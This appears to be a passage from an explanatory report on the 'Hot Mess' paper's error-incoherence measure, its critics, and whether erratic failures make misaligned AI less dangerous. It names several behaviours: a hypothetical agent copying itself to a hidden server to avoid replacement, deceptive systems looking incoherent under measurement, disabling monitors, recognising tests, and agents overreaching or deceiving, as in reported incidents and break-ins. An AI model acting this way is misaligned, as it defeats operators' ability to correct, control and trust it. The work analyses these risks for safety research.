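The nearly perfect model has the highest error-incoherence, well above that of the model that guesses. If a model always gives either the right answer or one particular wrong answer, its error-incoherence on that question equals its accuracy. The nearly perfect model would score 0.92 out of 1 on the consistency measure Rabanser and colleagues used, described in the previous section, because it nearly always succeeds.

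Across many questions, error-incoherence measures something different from accuracy. Suppose one model has a 98% chance of getting each of 100 questions right, while another always gets the same 98 right and the other two wrong. Both average 98% accuracy, but the second model has no variance, so its error-incoherence is 0. The difference matters to a user because a second attempt would usually correct the first model's mistakes but never the second's.

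Error-incoherence is easiest to see in programming, where unit tests check whether code works. If a model's code passes a test with probability p, the error is 1 − p and the variance is p(1 − p), so the error-incoherence, which is variance divided by error, is p. Over many tests, error-incoherence is roughly the chance that the model would pass a randomly chosen failed test if it tried again.

### What the researchers tested

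Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family, all from 2025 and well behind current models. They used multiple-choice questions from GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (general knowledge). They also used SWE-bench, in which an agent has to fix bugs in real software projects, and a set of safety questions, such as whether a model would accept changes to its goals.

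Each model attempted each question at least 30 times. For GPQA and MMLU, the researchers put ten different sets of example questions in the prompt and collected three answers with each set, so the variance includes the effect of changing the examples. They also asked the most capable models to give a probability for each option, so that an answer could show uncertainty instead of naming one option.

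For the main multiple-choice results, the researchers replaced squared error with a measure based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares probability distributions and penalises confident mistakes more heavily. Squared error gave similar trends.

### Longer attempts have more erratic errors

The researchers sorted the questions by a model's average reasoning length, divided them into equal groups, and calculated error-incoherence for each group. Error-incoherence rose with reasoning length on GPQA and with the number of actions on SWE-bench. On GPQA, Qwen3 models of different sizes had nearly the same error-incoherence at the same reasoning length, although the larger ones were more accurate.

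The safety results are weaker evidence. For the multiple-choice version, the paper shows only the question sets with noticeable trends. For the open-ended version, the researchers had no right answers to compare against, so they converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how much the lists varied. On most question sets, the answers varied more when the reasoning was longer, but answers can vary without being wrong.

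Models also got more questions wrong when they reasoned for longer, presumably because those questions were harder. Lower accuracy alone doesn't explain the result, because if accuracy had fallen evenly on every question, error-incoherence would have gone down, as the table shows. When the models reasoned briefly, their errors must therefore have been concentrated on a few questions that they got wrong almost every time.

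Some of those consistent errors may be correct answers marked wrong, because Hägele and colleagues assumed that the answer keys were correct. If a key is wrong, a model that always gives the true answer counts as consistently mistaken. Such questions would make up a larger share of the measured errors on easy material, where a good model makes few real mistakes.

To separate length from difficulty, the researchers split the attempts at each question at the median reasoning length. Accuracy was similar in both halves, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer half. They found the same on SWE-bench when they split the attempts by number of actions.

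The forum post *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for this result. A long chain of reasoning may make a plausible case for more of a question's answer options than a short one can. If so, longer attempts would end in more varied answers because the question has several arguable options, whichever model was answering.

Another experiment in the paper suggests that longer reasoning does not itself make errors erratic. When the researchers raised the reasoning budget, a setting for how much a model should reason, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If longer reasoning were the cause, error-incoherence should have risen. A model that spontaneously reasons for longer than usual may be having difficulty settling on an answer, which would explain the length and the varied answers. Hägele and colleagues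 suggest that a larger budget helps models go back and correct mistakes, but when they looked for this in Qwen3's reasoning by counting how often it wrote "Wait", they got no clear result.

Long reasoning is therefore a warning sign that a second attempt might give a different answer. The experiments don't show that cutting the reasoning short would make a model more consistent.

### Larger models show no single trend

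The researchers compared Qwen3 models of different sizes, up to 32 billion parameters, on MMLU and grouped the questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. On the easiest questions, their errors were also more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, but the trend was noisy.

As models got larger, bias fell at a similar rate in all the groups of questions, but variance fell much more slowly on hard questions. Error-incoherence rose on the hardest questions because variance made up a growing share of a shrinking error, not because the larger models' answers varied more. Results were similar for GPQA and for Google's Gemma 3 models. Meta's Llama 3 models were an exception on MMLU, where their error-incoherence didn't rise on the hardest questions. In both sets of questions, the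 length of reasoning predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

The researchers found a clearer trend in an artificial task. They trained small transformers, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function in four dimensions:

f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b)

Here b is the lowest point of the bowl, and the matrix A makes the bowl much steeper in some directions than in others. Each network learned to predict the next step from the current position, then followed its own predictions for 2,048 steps. Larger networks ended closer to the lowest point, but bias fell much faster than variance as network size increased. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably.

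However, variance in this experiment means variation across 4,096 different starting points, not across repeated attempts from the same one. The networks always output the most probable next token, so repeated attempts would have ended in the same place. Suppose a network always stops one unit short of the lowest point. If it starts from all sides of the bowl, its stopping points surround the lowest point and average out to it. Its bias would then be zero and all its error would count as variance, even though it makes the same mistake every time.

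The paper also includes a 2023 survey in which five people ranked 60 AI models, animals, humans and organisations by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. But the second group judged how well an entity's behaviour fits a single set of goals, not whether it repeats its errors, and a company with many conflicting aims can still make the same mistake every year.

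Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, later defended the results on size by pointing out that two of three settings showed a robust link between intelligence and incoherent errors. Those two settings, the survey and the bowl experiment, did not compare repeated attempts at the same task. The Qwen3 results are better evidence on whether more capable models fail consistently or erratically, and they are mixed.

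### Averaging removes only the erratic part

If errors vary between attempts, combining several attempts should cancel some of them out. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. As theory predicts, the average of E attempts had the same bias as a single attempt but only 1/E of the variance:

error of the average = bias² + variance / E

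For the model in the table that is right 60% of the time, averaging ten attempts would reduce the variance from 0.587 to 0.059, the total error from 0.8 to 0.27, and error-incoherence from 0.73 to 0.22. More averaging could not bring the error below 0.213, which is the bias. But if a user took the most common answer instead, it would almost always be right, so this bias does not mean that the model holds a particular false belief. Neither method would change anything for the model that always gives the same wrong answer.

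An agent usually can't average its actions, because it can't delete a folder in one attempt and restore it for the next. But it could compare several judgements before it acts. Suppose an agent mistakes live folders for spare copies 5% of the time, and its owner lets it delete a folder only if three judgements agree that it is a spare copy. If the errors are independent, all three judgements will be wrong about a live folder once in 8,000 times. But if the agent always misjudges the same 5% of live folders, all three judgements will be wrong about those folders, and the rule won't prevent their deletion.

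### Repeated runs of agents

Later in 2026, several other teams measured how consistent newer agents are by running them repeatedly on the same tasks. They did not repeat the comparisons of length and size, so their results don't confirm or refute those trends.

The largest of these tests is *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), in which agents carry out aircraft emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit. Twelve models each attempted 73 tasks three times. In 30.6% of the 876 combinations of model and task, the agent succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

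Qwen3.7-max and Gemini 3.5 Flash had almost the same success rate, about 59%, but Qwen3.7-max succeeded on all three runs for 51% of tasks and Gemini 3.5 Flash for 43%. This figure would have been about 21% if every task had offered the same 59% chance of success, and 59% if each model had either always succeeded or always failed at a given task. Both models were closer to 59%, so much of their failure was concentrated on particular tasks.

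The same study also looked at required steps that agents left out of failed runs. Depending on the model, the agent had carried out 44% to 89% of the omitted steps in at least one of its other two runs of the same task. Lack of ability can't easily explain those omissions, because the same agent performed the step on another attempt.

*SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on professional office software, reports both erratic and consistent failure on a single expense-reimbursement task. A Qwen model scored 0.80 on one run and 0.10 on another, while a model called Doubao scored 0.10 on all three runs. The paper suggests that Doubao failed the same way each time, although three equal scores could also come from different mistakes.

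Agents can also be erratic in completing a task but consistent in their conclusions. *ARIA* (2026) used an agent to test car infotainment software. It ran six scenarios five times each with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 25 of the 30 runs agreed with the most common result for their scenario. Most of the variation came from runs that stopped with an error before reaching a verdict. Runs of the same scenario that did reach a verdict all reached the same one.

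*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that one measure of similarity between runs predicted whether the agent's results were correct, while another did not. The paper concludes from this that consistent agents are not merely "consistently wrong". That conclusion is too strong for a benchmark of 19 tasks. Consistent runs tend to be right, but the agent may still make the same mistake every time on some tasks.

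A model might also repeat a mistake across different tasks, which error-incoherence doesn't measure because it compares attempts at the same question. *DeepEdu-F* (2026) examined an agent's 142 failures on 500 tasks and found that 115 resembled at least one later failure, even though the agent had received a lesson after each mistake. The researchers used an automated comparison of meaning to judge resemblance, and tasks from one benchmark are likely to resemble each other anyway. Still, an agent could fail on only half its attempts at every task and make the same kind of mistake whenever it fails.

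### The criticism and the revised text

The paper drew strong criticism on the forum LessWrong as soon as it appeared in February 2026. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objected that "incoherence" suggests a confused or ineffective system, while the paper measures only the share of error that comes from variance. He gave the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error comes from variance, but it makes so little error that nobody would ordinarily call it incoherent. The nearly perfect model in the table is another example of this problem.

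RobertM also argued that the paper emphasised the results in which larger models were more incoherent, even though error-incoherence stayed the same or fell with size in most experiments. For Gemma 3, it fell in four of five groups of questions. Third, he objected that the paper treats bias as a sign of misalignment, although a model may be biased only because it lacks ability. The smallest networks in the bowl experiment had a large bias, but they were not optimising toward some other point.

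A commenter added that varied behaviour is sometimes the best strategy. A good rock-paper-scissors player has to be unpredictable, and a writer may want a different suggestion each time. This mostly limits where the measurements apply, because error-incoherence has to be measured against a right answer, and these cases don't have a single one.

In their first reply, the authors agreed that the word had caused confusion. They said a more precise name for what they had studied would be "cross-sample error-consistency", meaning whether a model makes the same errors in separate attempts. They had not studied how many errors models make, or whether the errors within one attempt are related. They also agreed that some of their writing had overstated the implications for alignment, and promised to revise both the paper and its accompanying blog post.

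Sohl-Dickstein later announced the changes to the blog post, called parts of the original sloppy and took the blame for them, but he still defended the paper. In his view, the results on model size are complex but show that greater intelligence does not reliably make errors more consistent, and the link between task length and the consistency of errors is extremely robust.

The revised blog post uses the term "error incoherence" and describes its relationship with model intelligence as inconsistent. According to RobertM's quotations, the original list of implications included "Scale doesn't imply supercoherence", which could be read as a claim about how models behave in general. Hägele and colleagues now claim only that larger models' errors will not necessarily be more coherent. They also added the limitation that their method requires well-defined right answers and so can't establish much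 about open-ended or hidden goals.

The paper, *The Hot Mess of AI*, changed less. In the conference abstract, the researchers wrote that models become more incoherent the longer they reason. In the revised abstract, they wrote that the models' failures become more incoherent the longer the models reason. The appendix now uses the term "error-incoherence", but the abstract still uses "incoherence". The researchers also still predict in the abstract that future systems will be less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently.

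### Consistent errors without a wrong goal

The revision corrected the name of the measure but not the assumption that RobertM had questioned in his third objection. The blog post still contrasts erratic errors with "systematic misalignment", as if consistent errors came from wrong goals. But whether a failure is consistent and what caused it are separate questions, and all four combinations are possible:

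| | Caused by a wrong belief | Caused by a wrong goal |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent failure (mostly bias) | The route planner sends every car to the closed bridge | The CoinRun agent runs past the coin to the end of the level |
| Erratic failure (mostly variance) | The taxi network loses track of its position on some long rides | An agent that cares too little about damage deletes a live folder on some attempts and keeps it on others |

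A stable but wrong map belongs in the upper left. The route planner makes the same mistake whenever the old bridge is shut, so its error is entirely bias, even though its goal is right. The misinformed and indifferent agents in the earlier folder example would also have an error-incoherence of 0, because each would delete the folder every time.

Sohl-Dickstein replied to RobertM that lack of ability could itself cause a tendency to behave in a certain way. That is true, but how to fix the behavior depends on its cause. Better information would fix the route planner, but the CoinRun agent would still run past the coin.

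The paper further divides bias into a model's average departure from its training objective and that objective's departure from what the developers intended. This doesn't separate beliefs from goals either. A network that has learned false beliefs about the world and one that has learned a wrong goal from a good training objective would both depart from that objective consistently.

In most of the paper's experiments, a wrong goal isn't a plausible explanation for the model's errors. A model that gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question 30 times almost certainly has a false belief about chemistry. The GPQA and MMLU results therefore mainly concern two kinds of capability failure, stable false beliefs and unstable reasoning, and can't show how the balance between accidents and misalignment changes with capability.

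A mistake counts as variance only if the model doesn't repeat it, and a hard question can also produce the same misconception every time. A commenter on LessWrong was therefore too quick to call the result on length trivial on the grounds that harder tasks obviously lead to more mistakes and that mistakes count as variance.

Anthropic's replays of the 2026 break-ins show how the paper's interpretation could mislead when applied to an individual failure. If a model either does what its developers intended or doesn't, its error-incoherence is the share of attempts in which it does. Mythos 5 went ahead in about 45% of replays, so its error-incoherence is about 0.55. The internal research model stopped in only 5.5%, which gives 0.055. On the paper's interpretation, the research model's failure would look like misalignment and Mythos 5's more like an accident.

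Anthropic's belief-correction tests, described earlier, suggest the opposite. The research model, whose behaviour depended more on a false belief, was more consistent than the other model. However, the two sets of replays differed in design, so their scores aren't strictly comparable, and both models probably had some fault in both their beliefs and their goals.

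## Does incoherence make misalignment less dangerous?

Suppose a misaligned agent whose goal is to stay in operation learns that its operators will replace it next month. It could copy itself to a rented server, hide the copy and find a way to pay the rent. To succeed, it would need to have a mostly accurate picture of the company's security, keep the same goal for weeks, and take hundreds of actions without a serious mistake. Today's models are often incoherent, and incoherent beliefs, shifting goals or erratic actions could each ruin the plan. These three kinds of incoherence are reassuring to different degrees, and each also creates its own dangers.

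### Why a long plan is likely to fail

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent and it never repairs them, its chance of completing t steps is pᵗ. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* uses this to calculate the number of steps at which the chance of success falls to s:

number of steps = ln s / ln p

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Steps at which the chance falls to 50% |
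|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 |

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right would therefore usually fail at a 100-step escape. But this stops being reassuring if agents improve, because an agent that makes a tenth as many errors can carry out a plan ten times as long with the same chance of success.

In the essay that led to *The Hot Mess of AI*, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) made the broader argument that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. He pointed out that fears of a misaligned superintelligence usually assume the opposite, that it will be "supercoherent", meaning that it pursues one goal far more consistently than any person or institution does.

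Sohl-Dickstein tested this idea with the survey from the previous section. All 14 participants were scientists he knew, and four of them chose the entries. Those who ranked the entries by intelligence had to ignore how effectively each entry used its intelligence. Those who ranked them by coherence had to consider how well a single fixed goal explained each entry's behaviour, how consistent its goals were, and how far it avoided undermining itself. He didn't tell either group his hypothesis. In every category, entries ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. He concluded that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the determined pursuit of a wrong goal.

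Sohl-Dickstein calls the survey a pilot. The scientists largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, so they may have understood the question differently. They may also have rated simple things as coherent because simple behaviour is easy to describe. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that crows could be as coherent as sea anemones, and that people just understand fewer of the crows' actions. The choice of organisations may also have biased the result. An organisation probably needs either intelligence or coherence to become well known, so organisations with little of either would be missing from the list, and the two qualities would seem opposed even if they were unrelated. A commenter on *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* also doubted that a pattern among animals and people would carry over to AI, which develops very differently.

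The survey is therefore weak evidence that more intelligent systems have less unified goals. It provides no evidence about their beliefs, because none of its questions covered whether an entity's picture of the world was accurate or consistent.

### Erratic actions

The compounding calculation assumes that agents never repair their mistakes. If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten errors before they matter, it is in effect 99.9% reliable per step, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Good design can make much longer tasks feasible. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports completing a million-step task by dividing it into the smallest possible steps and correcting errors along the way.

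Ordinary agents repair much less. *ReflectPO* (2026) analysed runs by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, which recovered from only 19% of its erroneous steps. At that rate, the chance of completing 100 steps would rise from 37% to just 44%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, the agents had encountered evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. These figures exaggerate the problem because the study covered only failed runs, which leaves out successful repairs. They also rely on a language model's annotations.

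Errors aren't independent either. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls independence "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". It suggests that runs tend to go either well or badly wrong. This can make a long plan much more likely to succeed than the calculation implies. Suppose 2% of runs go wrong on half their steps and the rest have no errors. The average reliability is still 99% per step, but 98% of 100-step runs succeed.

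The evidence on how errors accumulate is mixed. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models in 23,392 runs and concluded that success falls faster than independent errors would predict. Qwen3 30B, for example, succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. If its errors were independent, it would have succeeded on 0.758⁴, or 33%, of tasks about four times as long, but it managed only 22%. However, the average for all ten models fell from 76.3% to 50.5%, well above the 34% or so that the same formula predicts, so errors compounded more slowly than predicted in some of the other models.

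Developers are also working to make agents less erratic, because agents that can complete long tasks are worth more to customers. The length of task agents can manage has grown exponentially, as described earlier. One reason errors compound is that models make more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones, but this has already become less important. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* found that making models larger didn't reduce this effect, but models that reasoned before answering were largely free of it. On a simple task of looking up and adding numbers, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't manage even four steps in a single turn without reasoning, while R1, its reasoning version, managed more than 100 and GPT-5 more than 2,100.

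Hägele and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect incoherence to persist. A language model is a dynamical system, meaning its state changes step by step according to a rule, and only a vanishingly small share of possible dynamical systems steadily optimise a fixed goal. The post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* includes a convincing reply, which RobertM had Claude Opus 4.5 write. Systems that produce grammatical English are just as rare, but developers have built them because training is a directed search rather than a random draw. Hägele and colleagues are probably right that coherence takes considerable effort, but developers are making that effort.

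A harmful act may also need very few steps. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes five steps 95% of the time. Wang and colleagues describe a run in which an agent at a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. The agent renamed the administrator account it was using to "Alex Turner" instead of finding him, sent its question to someone else, and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. Of the agent's 98 actions, only the renaming and the message changed anything outside the agent. If the renamed account had been a real one, the harm would have taken a single step, however badly the agent handled the rest of the task.

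Compounding errors remain a serious obstacle to a secret plan that other people would resist, because some mistakes can't be repaired. An agent can retype a failed command, but it can't undo alerting a security team. Erratic actions therefore make long, covert plans by current agents less likely to succeed, but offer little protection against short harmful acts.

### Less orderly but more powerful

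An agent's actions can be poorly coordinated and still have large effects. In the forum discussion of Sohl-Dickstein's essay, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, the user gwern argued that the essay depends on the false premise that a powerful agent must be more coherent than a weaker one to harm it. People are much less coherent than amoebas by the survey's standard, but they kill amoebas whenever they pour bleach down a drain, usually without noticing. The US Congress's laws bind everyone in the country, however low Congress ranks for coherence.

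The essay predicts accidents and accepts that they can do harm, so its claim isn't quite the one gwern attributes to it. But the bleach example shows why the term "industrial accident" may understate the danger. When one agent is vastly more powerful than another, its accidents can be as destructive as a deliberate attack.

Sohl-Dickstein also suggests that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. An agent with a capability of 100 that applies 30% of it coherently has an effectiveness of 30, while one with a capability of 10 that applies 90% has an effectiveness of only 9. Lower coherence therefore makes more capable systems less effective only if coherence falls faster than capability rises. The survey can't show whether this happens, because it produced rankings rather than amounts. Sohl-Dickstein proposes measuring effectiveness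 directly, and the growing length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete suggests that it is rising, at least for that kind of work.

A commenter on RobertM's post proposed separate names for two meanings of "coherence". Relative coherence is how well a system coordinates its parts compared with what small rearrangements of them could achieve. Absolute coherence is the ability to make many things work together. Google probably had more relative coherence when it had fewer than ten employees, but today it can organise far larger projects. The commenter also suggests that a nematode worm might have more relative coherence than a human, who might have more than the first AI that is substantially smarter than people. A young civilisation of orcas would still be much safer with the worm as a neighbour than with the human or the AI.

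The commenter thinks the survey measured something like relative coherence. How much harm a system can do depends much more on its absolute coherence, which can increase while relative coherence falls. A highly capable agent might even leave some of its disorder alone because it could achieve more by working on its other goals.

### Shifting goals

An agent whose goals keep changing will have difficulty carrying out a plan that takes weeks. If the agent in the opening example tries to escape on Monday but cares only about the quarterly accounts on Tuesday, it will abandon the half-finished copy of itself.

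Another commenter on RobertM's post used a similar point to defend Hägele and colleagues. A system that was very good at pursuing the wrong objective would usually know the best action for that objective and take it every time, so its failures should be consistent. If it chose a new objective each day, it would keep undoing its own work. Erratic failures are therefore some evidence against competent misalignment, though the commenter considers the paper's results extremely weak evidence about much more capable systems. RobertM replied that a deceptive system could look incoherent but friendly while researchers were measuring it.

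Variation between runs offers less protection if a single run is enough to do harm. Suppose an agent adopts a harmful goal in one run out of a thousand and pursues it steadily until that run ends. Its failures would look like random noise when compared across runs, but if users start a million runs a day, about a thousand will pursue the harmful goal. These runs would struggle to carry out a plan that takes months, unless they could leave each other notes in a shared memory, but each could still do whatever damage is possible in one run.

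Incoherence also makes an agent's good intentions less reliable. An agent that sincerely reports a concern for privacy in one run may give it no weight in the next. Something similar can happen within a single run. When a task becomes too long for a model to keep the whole record in view, software often replaces the earlier part with a summary. *The Horizon Gap* warns that a summary designed to keep information relevant to the task may drop a safety rule that hasn't yet come up. An agent that then breaks the rule has lost information about what it is allowed to do, and its goal may not have changed. But its promise at the start of the task doesn't protect its users, whether its goal has changed or it has only lost the rule.

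### Incoherent beliefs

Incoherent beliefs can ruin a plan even when the agent's goal is stable and each action is competent. *World Model Science* (2026) reports that in long runs, agents could take valid individual actions while misunderstanding the overall situation. A misaligned agent with this problem might carefully copy its files to a server that its operators had already discovered.

But an agent also needs accurate beliefs to know when not to try. Suppose an agent values a successful escape at 1 and a failed one at −1, because its operators would retrain it after a failure. If it thinks its chance of success is p, then:

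expected value of trying = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

The agent will try whenever it thinks its chance is above 50%. If the true chance is 5%, an agent with accurate beliefs will keep working normally and wait for a better opportunity. An agent that estimates its chance at 60% will try immediately. It will fail 19 times out of 20, but it may disable security systems or destroy backups before anyone stops it. So wrong beliefs can make a successful escape less likely and a harmful attempt more likely. But an agent that underestimates its chances may never try.

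### Would failures give enough warning?

An early failure could still be better than a patient agent's success, because it would alert people to the problem. Similarly, Sohl-Dickstein argues that incoherence in general would be "obvious at every stage of development", whereas a coherent system with a subtly wrong goal might seem cooperative until it turned on its developers.

Such warnings sometimes work, as when OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to find the Claude break-ins described earlier. But some of those break-ins had gone unnoticed for months. A warning is useful only if people notice it, understand what caused it and can tolerate the damage it brings.

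Incoherence makes it harder to identify why an agent did something harmful. Operators will investigate if an agent that never makes careless mistakes disables a monitor, but if the agent often changes the wrong settings, they may treat this as another mistake. Even when everyone knows that a system is erratic, they may not know which of its many possible mistakes will be the serious one.

Erratic behaviour also makes tests less informative. If an agent does something harmful in 1% of runs, 100 test runs have a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of missing it. An agent that does the same harmful thing every time will fail the first test, unless it recognises the test and behaves well. Developers would catch the 1% fault about 95% of the time with 300 runs, but they would need about 300,000 to have the same chance of catching a fault that appears in one run out of 100,000.

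Incoherence is therefore most useful as a warning when failures are frequent, recognisable and small, and least useful when they are rare and do great damage the first time.

### Should measured incoherence set priorities?

In *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, a Tech Policy Press article, Kinne (2026) objects to basing governance on results like those of Hägele and colleagues. She accepts that models' outputs vary more on harder tasks, but denies that organisations should therefore focus on preventing accidents instead of constraining misaligned goals.

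Hägele and colleagues make a somewhat weaker claim in their ethics statement, where they suggest focusing more on unpredictable accidents rather than solely on coherent malicious behaviour. In the abstract, however, they conclude that their results make it relatively more important to study reward hacking and misspecified goals, two ways training can teach a model the wrong thing. They drew two different priorities from the same measurements, which supports Kinne's view that the measurements don't determine either one.

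Kinne's main criticism builds on a limitation noted earlier, the need for known right answers. Organisations often lack these where they use AI. She is most worried about "epistemic drift", her term for when a model stays consistent and passes its checks while its outputs gradually move away from the truth. For example, a hospital's model might keep recommending a dose after new evidence showed it was too high. This report would class that as a stable wrong belief, not a wrong goal.

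Kinne says that splitting errors into bias and variance can't reveal such drift. That is true only if the answer key is missing or out of date, because drift would appear as bias when measured against current answers. She doesn't measure how common drift is. She cites a study of nearly 1,000 AI medical devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration, in which 43% of recalls came within a year of authorisation, disproportionately among devices that had not gone through clinical trials. This is better evidence of inadequate testing before release than of gradual drift afterwards. Kinne also has a commercial interest, since she founded a company with a method for detecting epistemic drift.

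Her objection to the governance conclusion is sound even if drift turns out to be rare, because error-incoherence doesn't measure how much damage each failure does. Suppose 95 of 100 failures are erratic and cost $1,000 each, while the other five come from a consistent fault and cost $100,000 each. The erratic failures would then account for only 16% of the total cost.

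## Which kind of failure deserves more effort in agents now in use?

If a few failures can cause most of the damage, a company that runs agents can't set its priorities by counting failures alone. It also needs to know how bad each kind of failure can get, whether anyone will notice it in time, and how to prevent it. Wrong beliefs may well cause more accidents today, though this can't be confirmed from the records. But wrong goals could do more damage in capable agents with broad access. Several of the best precautions limit the harm from both, so a company can do a lot to reduce that harm before it has to choose which kind of failure to prioritize.

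### How often each kind causes harm

At first sight, the statistics strongly suggest that capability failures are more common than misalignment. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI, classifies 261 incidents as failures of the AI system itself rather than, for example, fraud or discrimination. It lists 253 of these under "lack of capability or robustness", which leaves at most eight for the category of AI systems that pursue their own goals against people's wishes.

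But the capability category covers any system that doesn't perform reliably "under varying conditions". The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin would fit this description, although it is a standard example of misalignment. A language model assigned the labels from voluntary reports, which seldom show what a system believed when it acted. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, which describes a version with 1,600 incidents, mentions spot checks of the labels but no completed validation study. The initiative also reports that the capability category's share of incidents fell between 2021 and 2025. These accidents may not have become rarer, because the share of fraud and scams rose over the same period.

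Most recorded AI incidents don't involve agents, even on a broad definition that includes companion chatbots. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found 695 agent failures among 3,754 records from the AI Incident Database and a similar collection. In a sample of the records they had passed over, 8.2% also qualified, so they probably missed about 230 more. In 261 of the 695 cases, the agent did more than the user had asked or reached further than the user expected. The researchers deliberately avoided inferring intentions, so these agents may have misunderstood what they were allowed to do, or they may not have cared.

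*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 public reports, many of which only demonstrate a weakness. Someone suffered real harm in 184 cases, and 87 of these had no attacker. Agents therefore do a lot of damage even when nobody is trying to make them fail. However, slightly more than half of the failures in which a system acted without an attacker came from physical machines that don't use generative AI. The registry doesn't separate failures caused by wrong beliefs from those caused by wrong goals. It also can't give failure rates, because nobody knows how many agents ran without an incident. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

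Other collections concentrate on apparent misalignment. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. Because METR selected cases of this kind, we can't use them to estimate what share of all failures is caused by wrong goals. METR also scores how far each agent "knowingly" overreached, which requires a judgement about what the agent believed.

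The number of reports of this kind is growing fast. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Systems Show Rising Tendency to Ignore Instructions, Study Finds* describes a study that identified nearly 700 incidents of "scheming" between October 2025 and March 2026. The study counted systems that acted against users' intentions "and/or" acted covertly or deceptively, so it might include agents that misunderstood their instructions. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports over 300 incidents in July, nearly double the number in June. It attributes the count to the Loss of Control Observatory, a project funded by the UK government. According to Eastern Eye, the Observatory stressed that most of the incidents it recorded did no significant harm. Some of the increase could come from heavier use of agents and greater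 public interest in their failures.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* doesn't settle the question either. It defines reliability as how far a system works as its developer or user intended, so either a wrong belief or a wrong goal can make a system unreliable. Its examples include invented legal precedents and failures on unfamiliar inputs, while it discusses misalignment mainly as a possible route to a future loss of control. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) distinguishes schemes that classify why an incident happened from those that classify the harm. But even MIT's causal labels record only whether a human or an AI caused the incident, whether the outcome was intentional, and when it happened. An agent that deletes a folder without knowing it is live could get the same labels as one that knows but gives the loss too little weight.

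### How bad the harm can get

Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization might be more dangerous than a capability failure. They write that an agent with a wrong goal can use its capabilities to reach "arbitrarily bad states", citing a 2021 paper by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. In their view, a capability failure risks only accidents due to incompetence.

A simple example shows how a goal that leaves something out can have such bad results. Suppose a team has a disk of 100 gigabytes and values both free space, f, and stored data, d:

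value to the team = ln f + ln d, where f + d = 100

The best division is 50 gigabytes of data and 50 gigabytes of free space, which has a value of 7.8 to the team. An agent that counts only free space will keep deleting data. The value falls to 4.6 when one gigabyte of data remains, to 0 when a hundredth of a gigabyte remains, and without limit as the data approach zero. A more capable agent makes the outcome worse because it can delete more of the data.

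An agent that values the data but mistakes one live folder for a spare copy will delete that folder and leave the rest. It would have to make further mistakes to destroy everything, and it has a reason to stop when someone complains. These limits are the main reason to expect wrong goals to do more damage than mistaken beliefs.

But competence can also make a wrong belief more harmful. If an agent wrongly believes that every old file is backed up on another server, it may efficiently delete all the originals. An agent that searches through many plans will also tend to choose one whose value it overestimates. Suppose it compares 100 equally good plans, and its estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the plan that looks best will seem about 25 points better than it is. Searching through more plans with the same faulty world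 model can therefore lead the agent to overestimate its chosen plan by even more.

The damage also depends on what an agent can reach. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, how severe a loss of control could be depends partly on how critical the connected systems are, what resources the agent can use, and what it has permission to do. The same factors limit the damage from ordinary accidents. An agent that runs part of a power grid and misreads a sensor could do far more harm than an agent that has a terrible goal but can only edit one spreadsheet. However, an agent with a wrong goal may have a reason to seek more access, which a misinformed agent usually lacks.

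Many copies of a model can also share a single false belief. Suppose 10,000 companies each run a copy of the same agent, and each copy has a 0.1% chance per year of destroying its company's records. That averages ten accidents a year. If the copies fail independently, there will almost never be more than 30 in a year. But if they all share a false belief about a command, and the belief causes harm only after a rare software update, there may be no accidents in 999 years out of 1,000 and 10,000 in the other. Data-recovery firms and insurers could cope with ten accidents a year much more easily than with 10,000 at once.

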